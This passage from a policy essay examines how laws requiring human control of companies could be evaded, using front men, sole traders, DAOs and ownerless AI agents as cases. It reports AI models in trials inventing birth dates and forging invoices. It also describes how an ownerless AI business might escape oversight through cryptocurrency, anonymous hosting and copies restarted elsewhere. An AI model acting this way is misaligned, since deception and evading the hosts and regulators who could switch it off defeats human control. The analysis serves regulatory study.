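In the invented company, the sample and the threshold together cost $267 a day, or about five cents a decision, while reviewing everything costs $1.33 a decision. If the company earns $1 on a typical order, it could easily afford the cheaper checks, but full review would put it out of business. Sampling causes no delay because it can happen afterwards, and the threshold delays only 30 decisions in 5,000. The company would still lose some large contracts to a rival whose AI agrees to them at three in the morning, and it would find that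 loss harder to bear if the rival were not subject to the same law.

A rule requiring real review can be useful because review is expensive. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor involved, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. If that is right, denying those claims would save money only because nobody really reviewed them. A strict duty to review would have given Cigna a good reason to keep paying for the test.

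Competition will be a bigger problem once AI makes better decisions than the people checking it. If only 25 of the 5,000 decisions are bad, a reviewer who checks them all and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones stops 20. If the same reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones, the company loses about 249 good decisions. The review then loses the company money unless a bad decision costs more than 12 times what a good one earns, and the West Point study suggests that needless rejections are common. Directors would have an honest commercial reason to stop overriding the AI, and a law requiring human approval only for the sake of accuracy would be hard to defend.

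The better reason for reserving some decisions for people is that they depend on what people want from the business. An AI may know far better than the director what a heater should cost. It may also predict correctly that closing the factory in a small town would raise profits by 2 per cent, but the director still has to decide whether that is worth doing. The director will have more time to consider the question if someone else handles refunds.

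## Whether penalties and checks deter people from acting as front men

Planted errors and caps on approvals work on a director who means to do the job. A front man has already agreed not to do it, so the law has to make that agreement too risky or too expensive. Governments have tried to do this for decades in fields unrelated to AI. Foreigners have put land and businesses in the names of local citizens, investors have put medical practices in the names of doctors, and people banned from running companies have put them in the names of friends. How well governments have deterred these arrangements is a fair test of Byrnes's claim that evasion would take almost no effort.

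### Prison for both sides in the Philippines

The Philippines reserves land and several industries wholly or partly for its citizens. Foreigners who want a share sometimes pay a Filipino, known as a dummy, to hold it for them. Under *Commonwealth Act No. 108*, the Anti-Dummy Law of 1936, a citizen who lends his name to evade a nationality rule and a foreigner who profits from it each face 5 to 15 years in prison, plus a fine of at least the value of the right they obtained. Because the minimum fine rises with the value of the right, it can't become a small fixed cost of doing business.

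The law also covers control. NDV Law's *The Anti-Dummy Law in the Philippines* explains that foreigners may not manage or control a reserved business through Filipino nominees, so a nominee director can go to prison even if he holds no shares. The law is therefore much more like a control requirement than a ban on office. But in 1975 President Marcos's *Presidential Decree No. 715* let foreign investors sit on boards in proportion to the equity they were allowed to own, so an investor allowed 40 per cent of a company could openly take two of five seats. This was sensible because it gave honest investors less reason to hire a dummy. A rule on AI could similarly let an AI system advise a board openly.

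The hidden owner can also lose the property. NDV Law's *Anti-Dummy Law Prosecutions* cites a 2025 Supreme Court case, *Neunzig v. Court of Appeals*, for the rule that courts may treat a front arrangement as void if it gives a foreigner land he may not legally own. That foreigner would have great difficulty enforcing the dummy's private promise to obey him. The amended act gives the dummy another reason to break that promise, because a dummy who reports the scheme and helps convict the others escapes punishment and receives a quarter of the fine. In the $3 million example, that share would be $750,000 if the government collected the whole fine.

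It is hard to say how well the law deters dummies, because nobody knows how many there would be without it. It hasn't eliminated them. In April 2026 the justice department recommended charges against a group around Alice Guo, a former mayor, over the alleged "simulation of minimum capital stock" in a farming company, according to Diskurso PH (2026). The group already faced charges of falsifying documents about identity and nationality, and investigators asked for the additional charge partly to deter others. If prosecutors usually reach dummies only after some other scandal, even a 15-year sentence may not deter many people.

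### Thailand's checks on where the money came from

Thailand's Foreign Business Act bars foreign-owned companies from many kinds of business unless they get permission. The usual way round it is to have Thai citizens hold most of the shares on paper. In November 2026 a Bangkok court severely punished one such arrangement at China Railway No. 10 (Thailand), part of the joint venture building an office tower that collapsed in an earthquake in March 2025, killing at least 92 people. According to ABC News' *A Chinese executive is convicted* (2026), the court fined the company 1 million baht, about $29,000, and ordered it to stop operating. Its Chinese director received three years in prison. Two of the Thai shareholders received six years each and the third received three, all reduced by a fifth because they had confessed.

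The fine was trivial for a company that builds office towers, so the main penalty for the business was the order to close. The two main front men received longer sentences than the director they had fronted for, even after the reduction. Their confessions support LoPucki's point that front men talk. But the company's building had collapsed, which gave the authorities an unusually good reason to investigate it.

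Thai officials have been much quicker to identify suspects than to convict them. By early 2026 they had prosecuted more than 850 companies in cases involving $458 million in lost revenue, according to *Foreign buyers proceed with caution on Thai luxury villas after loophole closes* (Arcibal, 2026). In the twelve months to October, the business registry referred 62,467 entities to other agencies, including 2,236 to the Department of Special Investigation, according to *Weekly Insight #47* (Rattanarojmongkol, 2026). *Thai PM Orders Nationwide Crackdown on Illegal Nominee Land Holdings* (Thailand Business News, 2026) reports that the prime minister then ordered action by December against 1,397 entities suspected of holding land through nominees. Rattanarojmongkol notes that few cases reach court and that the convictions in the tower case can still be appealed.

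A cheaper measure may have had more effect. Since 1 August 2026, Thai investors in a Thai company have had to explain their investment and produce three months of bank statements if foreigners also invest in the company or can sign for it. The rule also applies when shareholders, directors or signatories change later, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026), so a company can't avoid the check by registering with genuine Thai investors and bringing in nominees a month afterwards. If a cleaner supposedly invested 2 million baht, her bank statements should show that she had the money, and if a foreigner lent it to her the week before, they will show the transfer.

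In the first 20 days, the registry flagged 141 new companies as likely to involve nominees, down from 561 in the same period of 2025, according to Rattanarojmongkol's *Weekly Insight #38*. From August to October it flagged 643, 77 per cent fewer than a year earlier. These are the ministry's own figures, and the commerce minister had to clarify that they cover only new registrations in the risk group (Post Today, 2026). More than 50,000 companies went to other agencies for retrospective checks.

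Such a large and sudden fall is good evidence that the check changed what people filed, but weaker evidence that foreigners stopped using front men. Some may have registered in July to avoid the check. Others may have moved the money into the nominee's account four months early, or chosen a structure that the registry doesn't flag. Officials already suspect that some are using naturalised Thai citizens instead. They screened 12,421 naturalised citizens with posts or shares in 16,504 active companies and marked 1,932 of the companies as high risk. These citizens are legally Thai and many presumably own their businesses honestly, so a registry that looks for front men by statistical profile will also flag many innocent people.

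Rattanarojmongkol adds that enforcement has focused on foreigners and their nominees and mostly missed the firms that designed and sold the structures. By November the watch-list had expanded to include law and accounting firms. Watching these firms seems worthwhile, because a firm that supplies 300 nominees is easier to find than the nominees themselves and has more to lose.

### Doctors who own a practice on paper

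The closest precedent for a rule on AI comes from American medicine, because the rule there is also meant to reserve a kind of decision for particular humans. Many US states bar companies owned by people who aren't doctors from practising medicine, so that investors can't influence treatment. Investors get round this with a "friendly physician", the industry's term for a licensed doctor who owns the practice on paper. The investors' management company rents the premises, employs the office staff and handles the billing, for fees that can take most of the profit. The doctor also signs an agreement that lets the management company control any transfer of the practice's shares, often at a nominal price, so it can replace a doctor who stops cooperating.

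The arrangement is often lawful if the doctor actually controls the medical decisions, and regulators have seldom tested whether the doctor does. Its success under an ownership rule that hardly anyone enforces is therefore little evidence of what serious penalties would do.

Oregon's legislature tried to close the gap in 2025 with SB 951. With some exceptions, a management company and its owners, officers and staff may no longer hold most of the shares in a medical practice it manages, or serve as the practice's directors or officers. The law also restricts agreements over share transfers and bars the management company from de facto control of matters that affect care, such as hiring doctors, setting their schedules and deciding how many clinical staff to employ. New arrangements have had to comply since January 2026, but most existing ones have until January 2029, so it is too early to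 judge the results.

The restriction on share transfers is the cleverest part, because a friendly physician is useful only while somebody can replace him. For the same reason, the nominee directors LoPucki describes promise to resign within seven days of being asked. A legislature could void such promises, along with undated resignation letters and options to buy a nominee's shares for a dollar. If the student then decided to keep the heater company, his hidden client would have no lawful way to remove him. Few clients would take that risk with a stranger from a freelancing website, though many would with a cousin.

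### Disqualified directors and identity checks in Britain

British courts can disqualify people from running companies for up to 15 years, and Britain disqualifies roughly a thousand directors a year. A disqualified person who wants to carry on can have a spouse or friend take the post. Since 4 March 2024, any appointment of a disqualified person as a director has been void, according to the law firm Gateley. This rule doesn't affect the spouse or friend, whose appointment is valid. The Ohio bill on AI personhood has the same weakness.

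Two older rules are more useful. A disqualified person who helps to manage a company, even indirectly, can go to prison for up to two years. And under section 15 of the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*, a person who manages a company on the instructions of someone he knows to be disqualified becomes personally liable for the debts it runs up during that time. A legislature could easily adapt the liability rule to AI by making anyone who signs for an AI, in breach of a control requirement, liable for the company's debts. That would frighten an accountant who owns a house but not a student with $500, so the rule would tend to push the work towards people with few assets. Thai officials have met this problem too, and Post Today mentions efforts to stop people misusing the names of welfare-card holders.

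Britain has also begun to check who its directors are. Its company register used to accept almost anything. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Britain began phasing in identity verification in March 2025 and made it compulsory for new directors that November.

A front man passes this check easily, because he is a real person with a real passport. The check still helps against AI-run companies, since software can invent a director in seconds. It also makes a cap on directorships enforceable and helps the police find directors. But it can't show who makes the decisions. Britain's planned exceptions to its ban on corporate directors have a similar limit. According to Gateley, a company could still sit on another company's board if all its own directors were humans with verified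 identities. This would ensure that there is a human at the end of the chain, but wouldn't require that person to do anything.

### How easily a stranger can buy an anonymous company

Most evidence about front men comes from people who were caught, who may be unusually careless. The experiment LoPucki cites avoids this problem. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 businesses that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, stressed confidentiality and asked which identity documents the seller would need. International standards require governments to ensure that investigators can trace a company's real owner, which in practice depends on sellers asking for proof of identity.

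The researchers chose at random which version of the email each recipient got, so they could attribute any large difference in the replies to the wording. In the basic version, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Norway. Other versions suggested corruption or terrorist financing, cited the international rules, mentioned penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for secrecy.

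Of the sellers who replied, 48 per cent didn't ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent who asked for none. Because many sellers never replied, the researchers also calculated how many a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company without asking about identity. The average was 12 across the mainly non-American sample, but 25 in tax havens and fewer than 8 in rich countries. In several places, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Denmark, the researchers never received such an offer, so the rule can work. *Anonymous shell companies*, a later paper by Allred, Findley and colleagues from the same project, also found that sellers in rich countries complied less than those in poorer countries or tax havens.

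Many sellers never replied, but most of them were probably not screening anyone. To test whether their silence was a polite way of turning down suspicious customers, the researchers sent them a harmless follow-up that asked only whether the business was still operating. More than 90 per cent ignored that too.

Warning sellers about international penalties made no significant difference, and neither did telling them about the rules. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) also reports no significant effect from citing international law. But when emails to American sellers mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforces disclosure, offers of a company without identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of approaches. A plausible explanation is that threats deter people when they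 think somebody will carry them out, and American businesses know that the IRS can audit them, whereas the international body that sets the standards never will.

When the customer offered to pay extra, the proportion of sellers who asked for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent. Offers that required no identification didn't rise, though, so sellers seem to have relaxed their checks rather than dropped them. One American seller in effect named a price for a front man. In an abusive reply to a customer who seemed linked to terrorism, he wrote that the company would need someone local "to put their name on it" and that he wouldn't consider it for less than $5,000 a month.

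A repeat of the experiment in 2020–21 found no improvement, although governments had introduced many new rules on beneficial ownership since the first. Findley and colleagues report that offers requiring no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches, while fully compliant replies fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the second list of sellers was different and the industry had changed, so the small rise in anonymous offers may mean nothing. The results also didn't count the new public registers, since most required no proof of identity. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that a decade of stricter rules had made anonymous companies much harder to buy.

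Both experiments measured what sellers offered by email. The researchers bought nothing, and some sellers might have asked for a passport before taking payment. The experiments also tested whether anyone checks the customer's identity, but even a strict seller would accept a front man with a valid passport.

### When hiring a front man pays

Simple arithmetic explains why a long prison sentence may deter less than people expect. Suppose a business gains an amount *G* in a year by using a front man instead of obeying the law. The chance that the authorities detect the arrangement is *p*. If they do, the business loses *A* and the front man suffers a penalty *L*, which counts prison as the sum he would pay to avoid it. His other costs, such as his time and worry, are *c*. The arrangement is profitable for the two of them together if

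*G* > *p*(*A* + *L*) + *c*

The front man's fee doesn't appear because it only moves money between the two of them. In this invented example, *G* is $200,000, *L* is $100,000 and *c* is $1,000.

| Who is punished | Chance of detection | Loss to the business | Expected cost | Profit from evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front man only | 2% | $0 | $3,000 | $197,000 |
| Front man only | 100% | $0 | $101,000 | $99,000 |
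| Both | 2% | $5 million | $103,000 | $97,000 |
| Both | 5% | $5 million | $256,000 | −$56,000 |

If the law punishes only the front man, evasion is profitable even when the authorities are certain to catch him. At a 2 per cent chance of detection, he needs only $3,000 a year to justify the risk, and the student in the earlier example gets $4,800. Even if the business paid the American seller's $60,000 a year, it would still make a large profit. If the business also stands to lose $5 million, evasion is far less attractive but still profitable at a 2 per cent chance of detection. It becomes unprofitable once that chance reaches about 4 per cent.

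In the third row, doubling the front man's penalty would add just $2,000 to the expected cost. Doubling the loss to the business would add $100,000, and raising the chance of detection from 2 to 3 per cent would add $51,000. A legislature should therefore aim the main penalty at the assets of the business and its real owner, and spend money on finding them. The Philippine fine, which rises with the value of the right, and the Thai court's order to close the company both do this. The front man's penalty still needs to be large enough that he would rather confess than protect his client, especially if the law offers him immunity and part of the fine.

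However, if the business owns only $50,000 and the court can't reach its owner, the expected cost at a 5 per cent chance of detection is $8,500, whatever penalty the statute provides. The threat works best against a company with land, factories or a valuable licence and a modest profit from evasion. A software business with few assets and high profits is much harder to deter. If a company is worth $1 million and gains $200,000 a year by evading the rule, the chance of detection would have to be about 18 per cent a year to deter it. Minimum capital rules like Delaware's would help somewhat, because they leave money in the company for a court to take.

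Very large penalties on assets can also do harm. If the state seizes everything a heater company owns, nothing is left for the customers whose houses burned down, so victims should be paid first. Courts will also make mistakes. A careful owner may go a whole year without rejecting one of the AI's proposals, and it would be unjust to take $5 million from her on that evidence. The heaviest penalties should require clearer evidence, such as a secret agreement that gives someone else the power to replace the director or control the bank account.

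The model also assumes that people weigh the pay against the risk of prison. Many would refuse to sign false papers at any realistic price, and others would accept without thinking about prison. American sellers' response to the IRS suggests that the chance of enforcement matters to people in this business, but nobody has measured *p* for front men in general. It can't be calculated from the Thai figures, because a referral doesn't prove that a company had nominees and nobody knows how many companies escaped notice.

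### What changes when an AI makes the decisions

Most of these methods are designed to find a hidden human, and they should work reasonably well when there is one. The student's client has to put money into the heater company and take profits out, so a check like Thailand's on the source of funds could expose him. The same check would not expose a woman who starts a company with her own savings and lets an AI run it. She has no client, pays no nominee and tells no lies about ownership. She is in effect both the owner and the front man, so she has no accomplice who could confess or claim a reward for reporting her. An investigator would need the company's logs, or an employee who had noticed that she never made a decision.

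Foreign ownership is also relatively simple to establish, because it depends on whether a shareholder is a Thai citizen and who supplied the money. Control by an AI is a matter of degree. The Oregon law's long list of medical and staffing decisions suggests that the same is true of control of a medical practice. The more judgement a court needs to decide whether someone broke the rule, the lower the chance of a conviction and the weaker the deterrent.

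Front men can tell investigators only what they know. In December 2009, officials in Bangkok searched a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. Findley and colleagues write in their book on the experiment that investigators could not trace the company beyond its nominee director, Lu Zhang, and that the people behind the deal remained at large. New Zealand law at the time didn't require the company to name them. The student who thinks he works for a man in Rotterdam would likewise be unable to tell the police who he really works for.

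An AI could also search for front men faster than a human can. Sending twelve emails might take a person an hour, which is already a minor obstacle to buying an anonymous company. Software could email every seller in the world in a morning. A check that stops 90 per cent of attempts is therefore much less effective against an AI that keeps trying, unless the sellers who refuse also report the approach. A few careless sellers could serve the whole market, which is a further reason to license and inspect sellers.

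The gain from using a front man may also grow. A foreigner who uses a Thai nominee gains access to one restricted market, whereas almost every company might gain from the kind of AI manager Byrnes expects. If the gain were $2 million instead of $200,000 and the penalties were the same as in the table, evasion would be profitable unless the chance of detection exceeded about 39 per cent. As far as anyone can tell, no government has come close to catching that share of front men, and raising the penalty would help only if the company had more assets to lose.

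Some differences favour the police. An AI generally leaves logs with whoever runs it and needs computing power that somebody has to pay for, so hosting companies could do some of the checks that sellers of companies do badly. An AI might also refuse to take part. A model like Claude Fable 5.2, which refused to enter a false birth date, would be of little use to a front man who has to tell the bank that he runs the company. The evader would have to find a model that would go along with the deception, or hide the papers' contents from the AI.

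## What an AI-run business can do without incorporating

An AI-run business needs a front man mainly because a company's papers must name a human. Byrnes's other workaround is to run the business without forming a company. In most trades this requires no permission. A plumber who bills customers in her own name, for example, already runs an unincorporated business. If an AI made all her decisions, a law about who may direct a company wouldn't apply to her. But she would go without a company's legal privileges and face some harsh default rules.

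### What a business loses without a company

The greatest loss from not incorporating is limited liability. Suppose two friends let an AI run a heater business from a joint bank account, and the heaters cause $2 million of fire damage. Because there is no LLC, the victims can seek compensation from the friends' savings and houses.

A business with a single owner has no legal existence apart from that owner. A self-employed plumber, for example, personally owns her van, web domain and contracts. They pass to her heirs when she dies, and she has to sue in her own name if a customer doesn't pay. Her bank will want to see her passport even if another person or an AI runs the business.

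The law treats two or more owners of a business as a partnership by default. California's rule covers any two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). The two friends don't have to sign anything or know what a partnership is. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. A victim could collect the whole $2 million from the richer friend, who would then have to recover a share from the other.

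A partner must be a human or a legal person such as a company, so an AI can't be one. A human who goes into business with an AI is therefore a sole trader using software. Two AI systems that trade together aren't a partnership either, and if no human or company owns the business, the default rule makes nobody liable.

Operating as a sole trader is the simplest way around the rules proposed so far. Ohio's bill bars AI from managing corporations, partnerships and other legal entities, and a sole trader is none of these. Hoel and Aguirre's control requirement applies to companies. The plumber could leave every decision to an AI without breaching either rule. She would still be liable for whatever it did, which should satisfy people who mainly want someone to answer for harm. A legislature that wants humans to make the decisions would have to apply its rule to every kind of business.

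### Who counts as a partner in a DAO

The best evidence of how courts treat unregistered businesses comes from DAOs. Hoppe (2026) explains in *What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO* that these organizations make decisions by online vote instead of through a board of directors. People who buy a DAO's digital tokens can usually vote. Some founders chose this form partly because they hoped it would leave nobody for a court to hold responsible.

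Kyle Kistner and Tom Bean had an LLC that ran bZx, a service for lending and trading cryptocurrency. In August 2021 they handed control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". Three months later a developer opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email, and a hacker used the developer's passwords to take about $55 million from users. The users said the DAO's plan to compensate them would take thousands of years.

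In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that everyone who held a token was a partner. The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law, but the judge disagreed, pointing out that the founders could have registered an LLC and had chosen not to. Kistner and two investment firms remained defendants. The judge dismissed the claims against Bean because he had too little connection with California, and those against two of the founders' LLCs because the users had not shown that the LLCs were partners.

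The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the same business under its new name, Ooki DAO. The agency first had to establish that the DAO could be sued. *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All* recounts that in December 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Ooki was an unincorporated association under California law. The DAO put up no defence, and in June 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered it to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, 2023). In a statement the next day, the CFTC (2023) stressed the court's holding that a DAO is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The agency had separately found the two founders liable, as members, for any debts arising from the DAO's violations.

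Lido, the subject of the third case, is much larger. It pools customers' cryptocurrency, uses it to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and keeps 5 per cent of the rewards. According to the complaint, it was using more than $30 billion in this way, which would earn Lido about $50 million a year. Its founders live in Cyprus, on a remote Australian island and at an unknown address. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on about 132 Lido tokens, sued the DAO for selling unregistered securities. He also sued four investment firms that he said were its partners.

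A company called Dolphin argued in court that Lido was only software running without human management, so nobody could sue it. The judge rejected this because Lido allegedly held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. He wrote that the investors "do not have the audacity to argue that Lido is just software". Three of the four investors remained defendants: Paradigm, which had allegedly guided Lido's development; Andreessen Horowitz, which had bought $70 million of tokens and promised to take part in governance; and Dragonfly, which had voted to sell itself more tokens. The judge dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens.

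None of these rulings followed a trial. In the bZx and Lido cases, the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Ooki DAO lost by default because it never defended itself, though the judge first considered objections from outsiders, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that the CFTC couldn't sue the DAO and hadn't properly served it. The lawsuits are likely to stay in open court. Duane Morris (2025), a law firm, reports that the Lido court found in September 2025 that defendants had waited too long to ask for private arbitration, and that an appeal court ruled the same way a month later in a similar case, *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy*. The rulings are good evidence that calling a business a DAO doesn't make its owners immune from liability, but weaker evidence about who will eventually pay.

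### Why partnership law may reward owners who do nothing

The two partnership rulings differ on who counts as a partner, which matters a great deal for AI. In the bZx case, holding a token was enough. In the other, Samuels argued that the partners are only those who can meaningfully take part in running the business, and the judge accepted this narrower test for the time being. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* accordingly warns that token holders who actively participate in governance may be personally liable.

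An investor who read that warning would have good reason to stop voting. If the investors also put an AI in charge, so that nobody needed to vote, they could argue they were as passive as Robot Ventures. On the narrower test, then, partnership law would penalise humans for supervising the business and spare those who leave it to the software, which is the opposite of what Hoel and Aguirre want.

The argument might not work. California presumes that a person who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, so investors who took the AI's profits would have to rebut that presumption. The judge in the bZx case also cited an older ruling that courts won't tolerate partnerships designed to provide the benefits of commerce without the liabilities. But he also quoted authority that some participation in management is "virtually essential" to a partnership. The courts in the DAO cases didn't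 have to resolve this tension, because humans were plainly running the DAOs. A legislature could settle it by making anyone who shares in the profits of an unregistered AI-run business liable as a partner, with exceptions for wages, rent and interest.

The rule also works only on people a court can reach. Lido's founders "apparently cannot be hauled into court in the United States", and Samuels sued Californian investors instead. An AI-run business whose owners all lived abroad and kept their names off the blockchain would be a much less attractive target for a lawsuit.

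### State laws that let DAOs register

Unlimited liability gives anyone with money a strong reason to register, and several US states have made this easy. Besides the Vermont and Wyoming laws that Bayern welcomed, Tennessee lets a DAO register as a type of LLC. Utah and New Hampshire go further and treat a DAO as a legal entity in its own right, and New Hampshire keeps a public register of DAOs on a blockchain. The Marshall Islands offers something similar. In each case the members get limited liability and the organisation can own property and sue.

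These laws partly help a government that wants to regulate AI-run businesses. A registered DAO has an address, a filing and usually someone to accept legal papers, so a control requirement could apply to it as it would to any other company. The threat of partnership liability is a large part of why businesses register, and it works at no cost to the state.

The statutes were not written to keep humans in charge, though. Tennessee's lets "a person" form a decentralised organisation by having at least one member sign the papers, and that person need not be a member. Under the state's 2026 law an AI is not a person, so an AI couldn't do this directly. But the state's code counts companies as persons, so an existing organisation run by software could apparently form a new one, with a hired lawyer to deliver the papers. An AI that held most of the voting tokens could win every vote without holding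 any office. A ban on AI office-holders wouldn't prevent this, and a ban on AI ownership like Ohio's would work only if someone found out that an AI held the tokens.

### Software that nobody can change

Dolphin's argument that a business was "just software" failed for Lido, but a different form of it succeeded for Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hide where cryptocurrency came from. A user sends, say, 100 ether to a pool, receives a secret key, and later uses the key to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Anyone watching the blockchain could match the deposit to the withdrawal if the pool had only one user, but not if it had thousands.

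Some of the users were North Korean hackers, and in 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with its property. Six users sued. They wanted privacy for ordinary reasons, such as hiding a donation to Ukraine from Russian hackers. They won in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, 2024) because the developers had permanently given up their power to alter or remove the pool programs. The developers had done this in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

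The sanctions statute covers "property", and the court held that property must be something a person can own. Ownership includes the power to keep other people out, which nobody had over these pools. They kept running even under sanctions, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The Treasury replied that its regulations counted contracts and services as property. The court answered that a contract needs two parties, and here the other side was only code. It rejected a comparison with a vending machine because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. The court also took "services" to mean human effort, which the programs did not involve.

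The ruling didn't protect the people involved from prosecution. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but that August a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

An AI business would find it very hard to put itself beyond the law's reach by following *Van Loon*. The pools were safe from sanctions because they could never change, and a program that can never change can't renegotiate with a supplier or drop a product that isn't selling. A capable AI model is also far too large to run on a blockchain. It needs ordinary computers, whose owner can switch them off, so it is much more like the vending machine. The court expressly distinguished programs that somebody still controls, because those have an operator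 a user can make a contract with.

An AI could still use such programs as tools, for instance to hide its payments. The court's reading of "service" may matter more in the long run, because if other courts also took the word to require human effort, statutes that regulate services might not cover work that an AI does alone. Judge Willett invited Congress to update the sanctions law, and legislatures could close such gaps fairly easily by defining services to include those performed by software.

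### A business with no human owner

An AI with no company, human owner or investors could still hold money. Anyone who has the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and the blockchain doesn't check whether the key-holder is human. An AI account named AIXBT, which posts on the social network X, has sent money from a wallet by posting instructions. The risk is that someone else can take control of the AI and steal the money, as happened when an intruder broke into the dashboard that controls AIXBT and had it send away 55 ether, then worth about $100,000.

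An AI with no owner could not sue someone who stole money it held, as a human victim could, because the money would not legally belong to it. Under Ohio's bill, the money would belong to whoever was responsible for the AI. Under Fagan's proposal for ownerless software, the first party to take custody of the system could become its owner. An AI that made a fortune would therefore be an attractive target for capture, and it could safely keep only property that neither courts nor thieves could reach.

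The AI could pay people to do what it can't, such as collecting a parcel or signing for a delivery, but neither side could enforce the agreement. If a courier took $80 in advance and vanished, the AI would have no claim, and if the AI failed to pay afterwards, the courier would have nobody to sue. Small jobs paid for in stages might work. For larger jobs the AI would need to offer more, most obviously a share of the profits, but accepting a share is risky. If two helpers each took 10 per cent, a court could presume they were partners and hold them liable for everything the business owed. The business would then have human owners, though they probably wouldn't have much money to cover its debts.

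An AI agent running a business would always have to pay for computing. With $5,000 and a computing bill of $40 a day, it could last 125 days without a sale. Some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency and require little more than an email address, so an agent might rent a server without human help. But none of the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' trial made a profit, even with a bank account and debit card provided. An agent without either would have a harder time, at least until models improve.

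### Banks, payment firms and hosts

The businesses an AI depends on are easier to regulate than the AI. Banks and card companies already have to identify their customers. The CFTC charged Ooki, among other things, with having no programme for doing so. An AI with no human owner would need a false identity or a helper's account, which the helper could empty.

An AI can use cryptocurrency to avoid banks, but only when dealing with people who accept it. Most customers prefer to pay by card, and so far few landlords or wholesalers accept ether. Dollar-linked tokens are more convenient, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars generally check their customers' identities. These controls would stop an AI from secretly building a large ordinary business, but they would do little to stop a business that earned cryptocurrency from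 other software and spent it on computing.

Courts can also act through web hosts, as the Ooki judgment shows. The court ordered the DAO to take down its trading pages. The DAO hadn't come to court, and there was little reason to expect it to obey, so the order also bound any company in the United States that provided web hosting or domain names for the site. Once notified, such a company had to remove the pages, keep all the documents and tell the CFTC about any other sites it knew of. This meant the CFTC could get the pages removed without finding the token holders or knowing how many there were.

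The order covered only providers in the United States, so a host elsewhere could put up a copy of the site. It also removed only the web pages, not the trading programs, which were on a blockchain. That might have been enough for Ooki, since most customers probably arrived through the website. The same kind of order could do more against an AI-run business, because a host may be running the AI itself. If the host switches off the AI's server, the business can't make decisions until a copy of the AI starts up somewhere else.

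Hosts would need some way to tell which customers to refuse, because an invoice doesn't show whether a server holds a holiday-booking site or an AI that nobody owns. A rule could require hosts to verify the identity of anyone who rents enough computing power to run a capable model, and a registry of agents like Hoel and Aguirre's would give them a record to check. A human could still rent the server and let the AI run unsupervised, but that human would then be the owner or operator and could be sued.

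The developer of the AI model may be best placed to detect and stop such a business. When a business uses a model through the developer's service, the developer has a paying account on file, can look for signs of fraud and can cut the business off within minutes. The developer loses that control if the business downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. Regulators would then have to turn to the hosts or whoever sold the hardware.

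### AI that refuses to break the law

Another approach is to build the restraint into the AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal acts, even when their users order them. They are mainly concerned with high-stakes uses such as government, where an agent that obeyed every order could help an official commit crimes that human staff would refuse to take part in. They also suggest that the law could place duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and so without first recognising them as people.

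Law-following agents suit unincorporated businesses particularly well, because the protection they offer doesn't depend on finding a defendant. An agent that won't send a false invoice protects the recipient whether it works for a large company, a plumber or nobody. Such agents could also make other rules much easier to enforce. If a statute required every AI-run business to have a human in control, a law-following agent would refuse to run a business that lacked one. Anyone evading the rule would then have to deceive the agent as well as the authorities.

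That last possibility is a weakness, because an agent can read a statute but may have no way of knowing whether the man who emails it is in charge or is a student paid $400 a month. Much of the law is also less clear than the rule against false invoices. Lawyers disagree about whether a passive token holder is a partner, and an agent that refused to act whenever the law was uncertain would be useless for business. Developers would have to decide how confident an agent must be that an act is illegal before it refuses, and which country's law it should follow when a seller in Ohio deals with a buyer in Thailand.

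A law-following AI also would not prevent lawful conduct. The plumber currently breaks no law by leaving her business to an AI, so a law-following agent would help her do it. Such agents would make a good restriction more effective, but lawmakers would still have to pass it.

Current models are far from reliably obeying the law. In trials by Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, models invented birth dates and produced false invoices. People who want an agent for crime would choose a model that behaves like that, or retrain a downloaded one until it stopped refusing. But if most of the capable models refused, criminals would have to use worse ones or do more of the work themselves.

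### Which businesses could manage without a company

How well the workaround performs depends on what the business sells, and on whether a human owns it.

| Business | One human owner, no company | No human owner |
|---|---|---|
| Research, coding or trading, paid in cryptocurrency | Easy | Possible while it can pay for computing |
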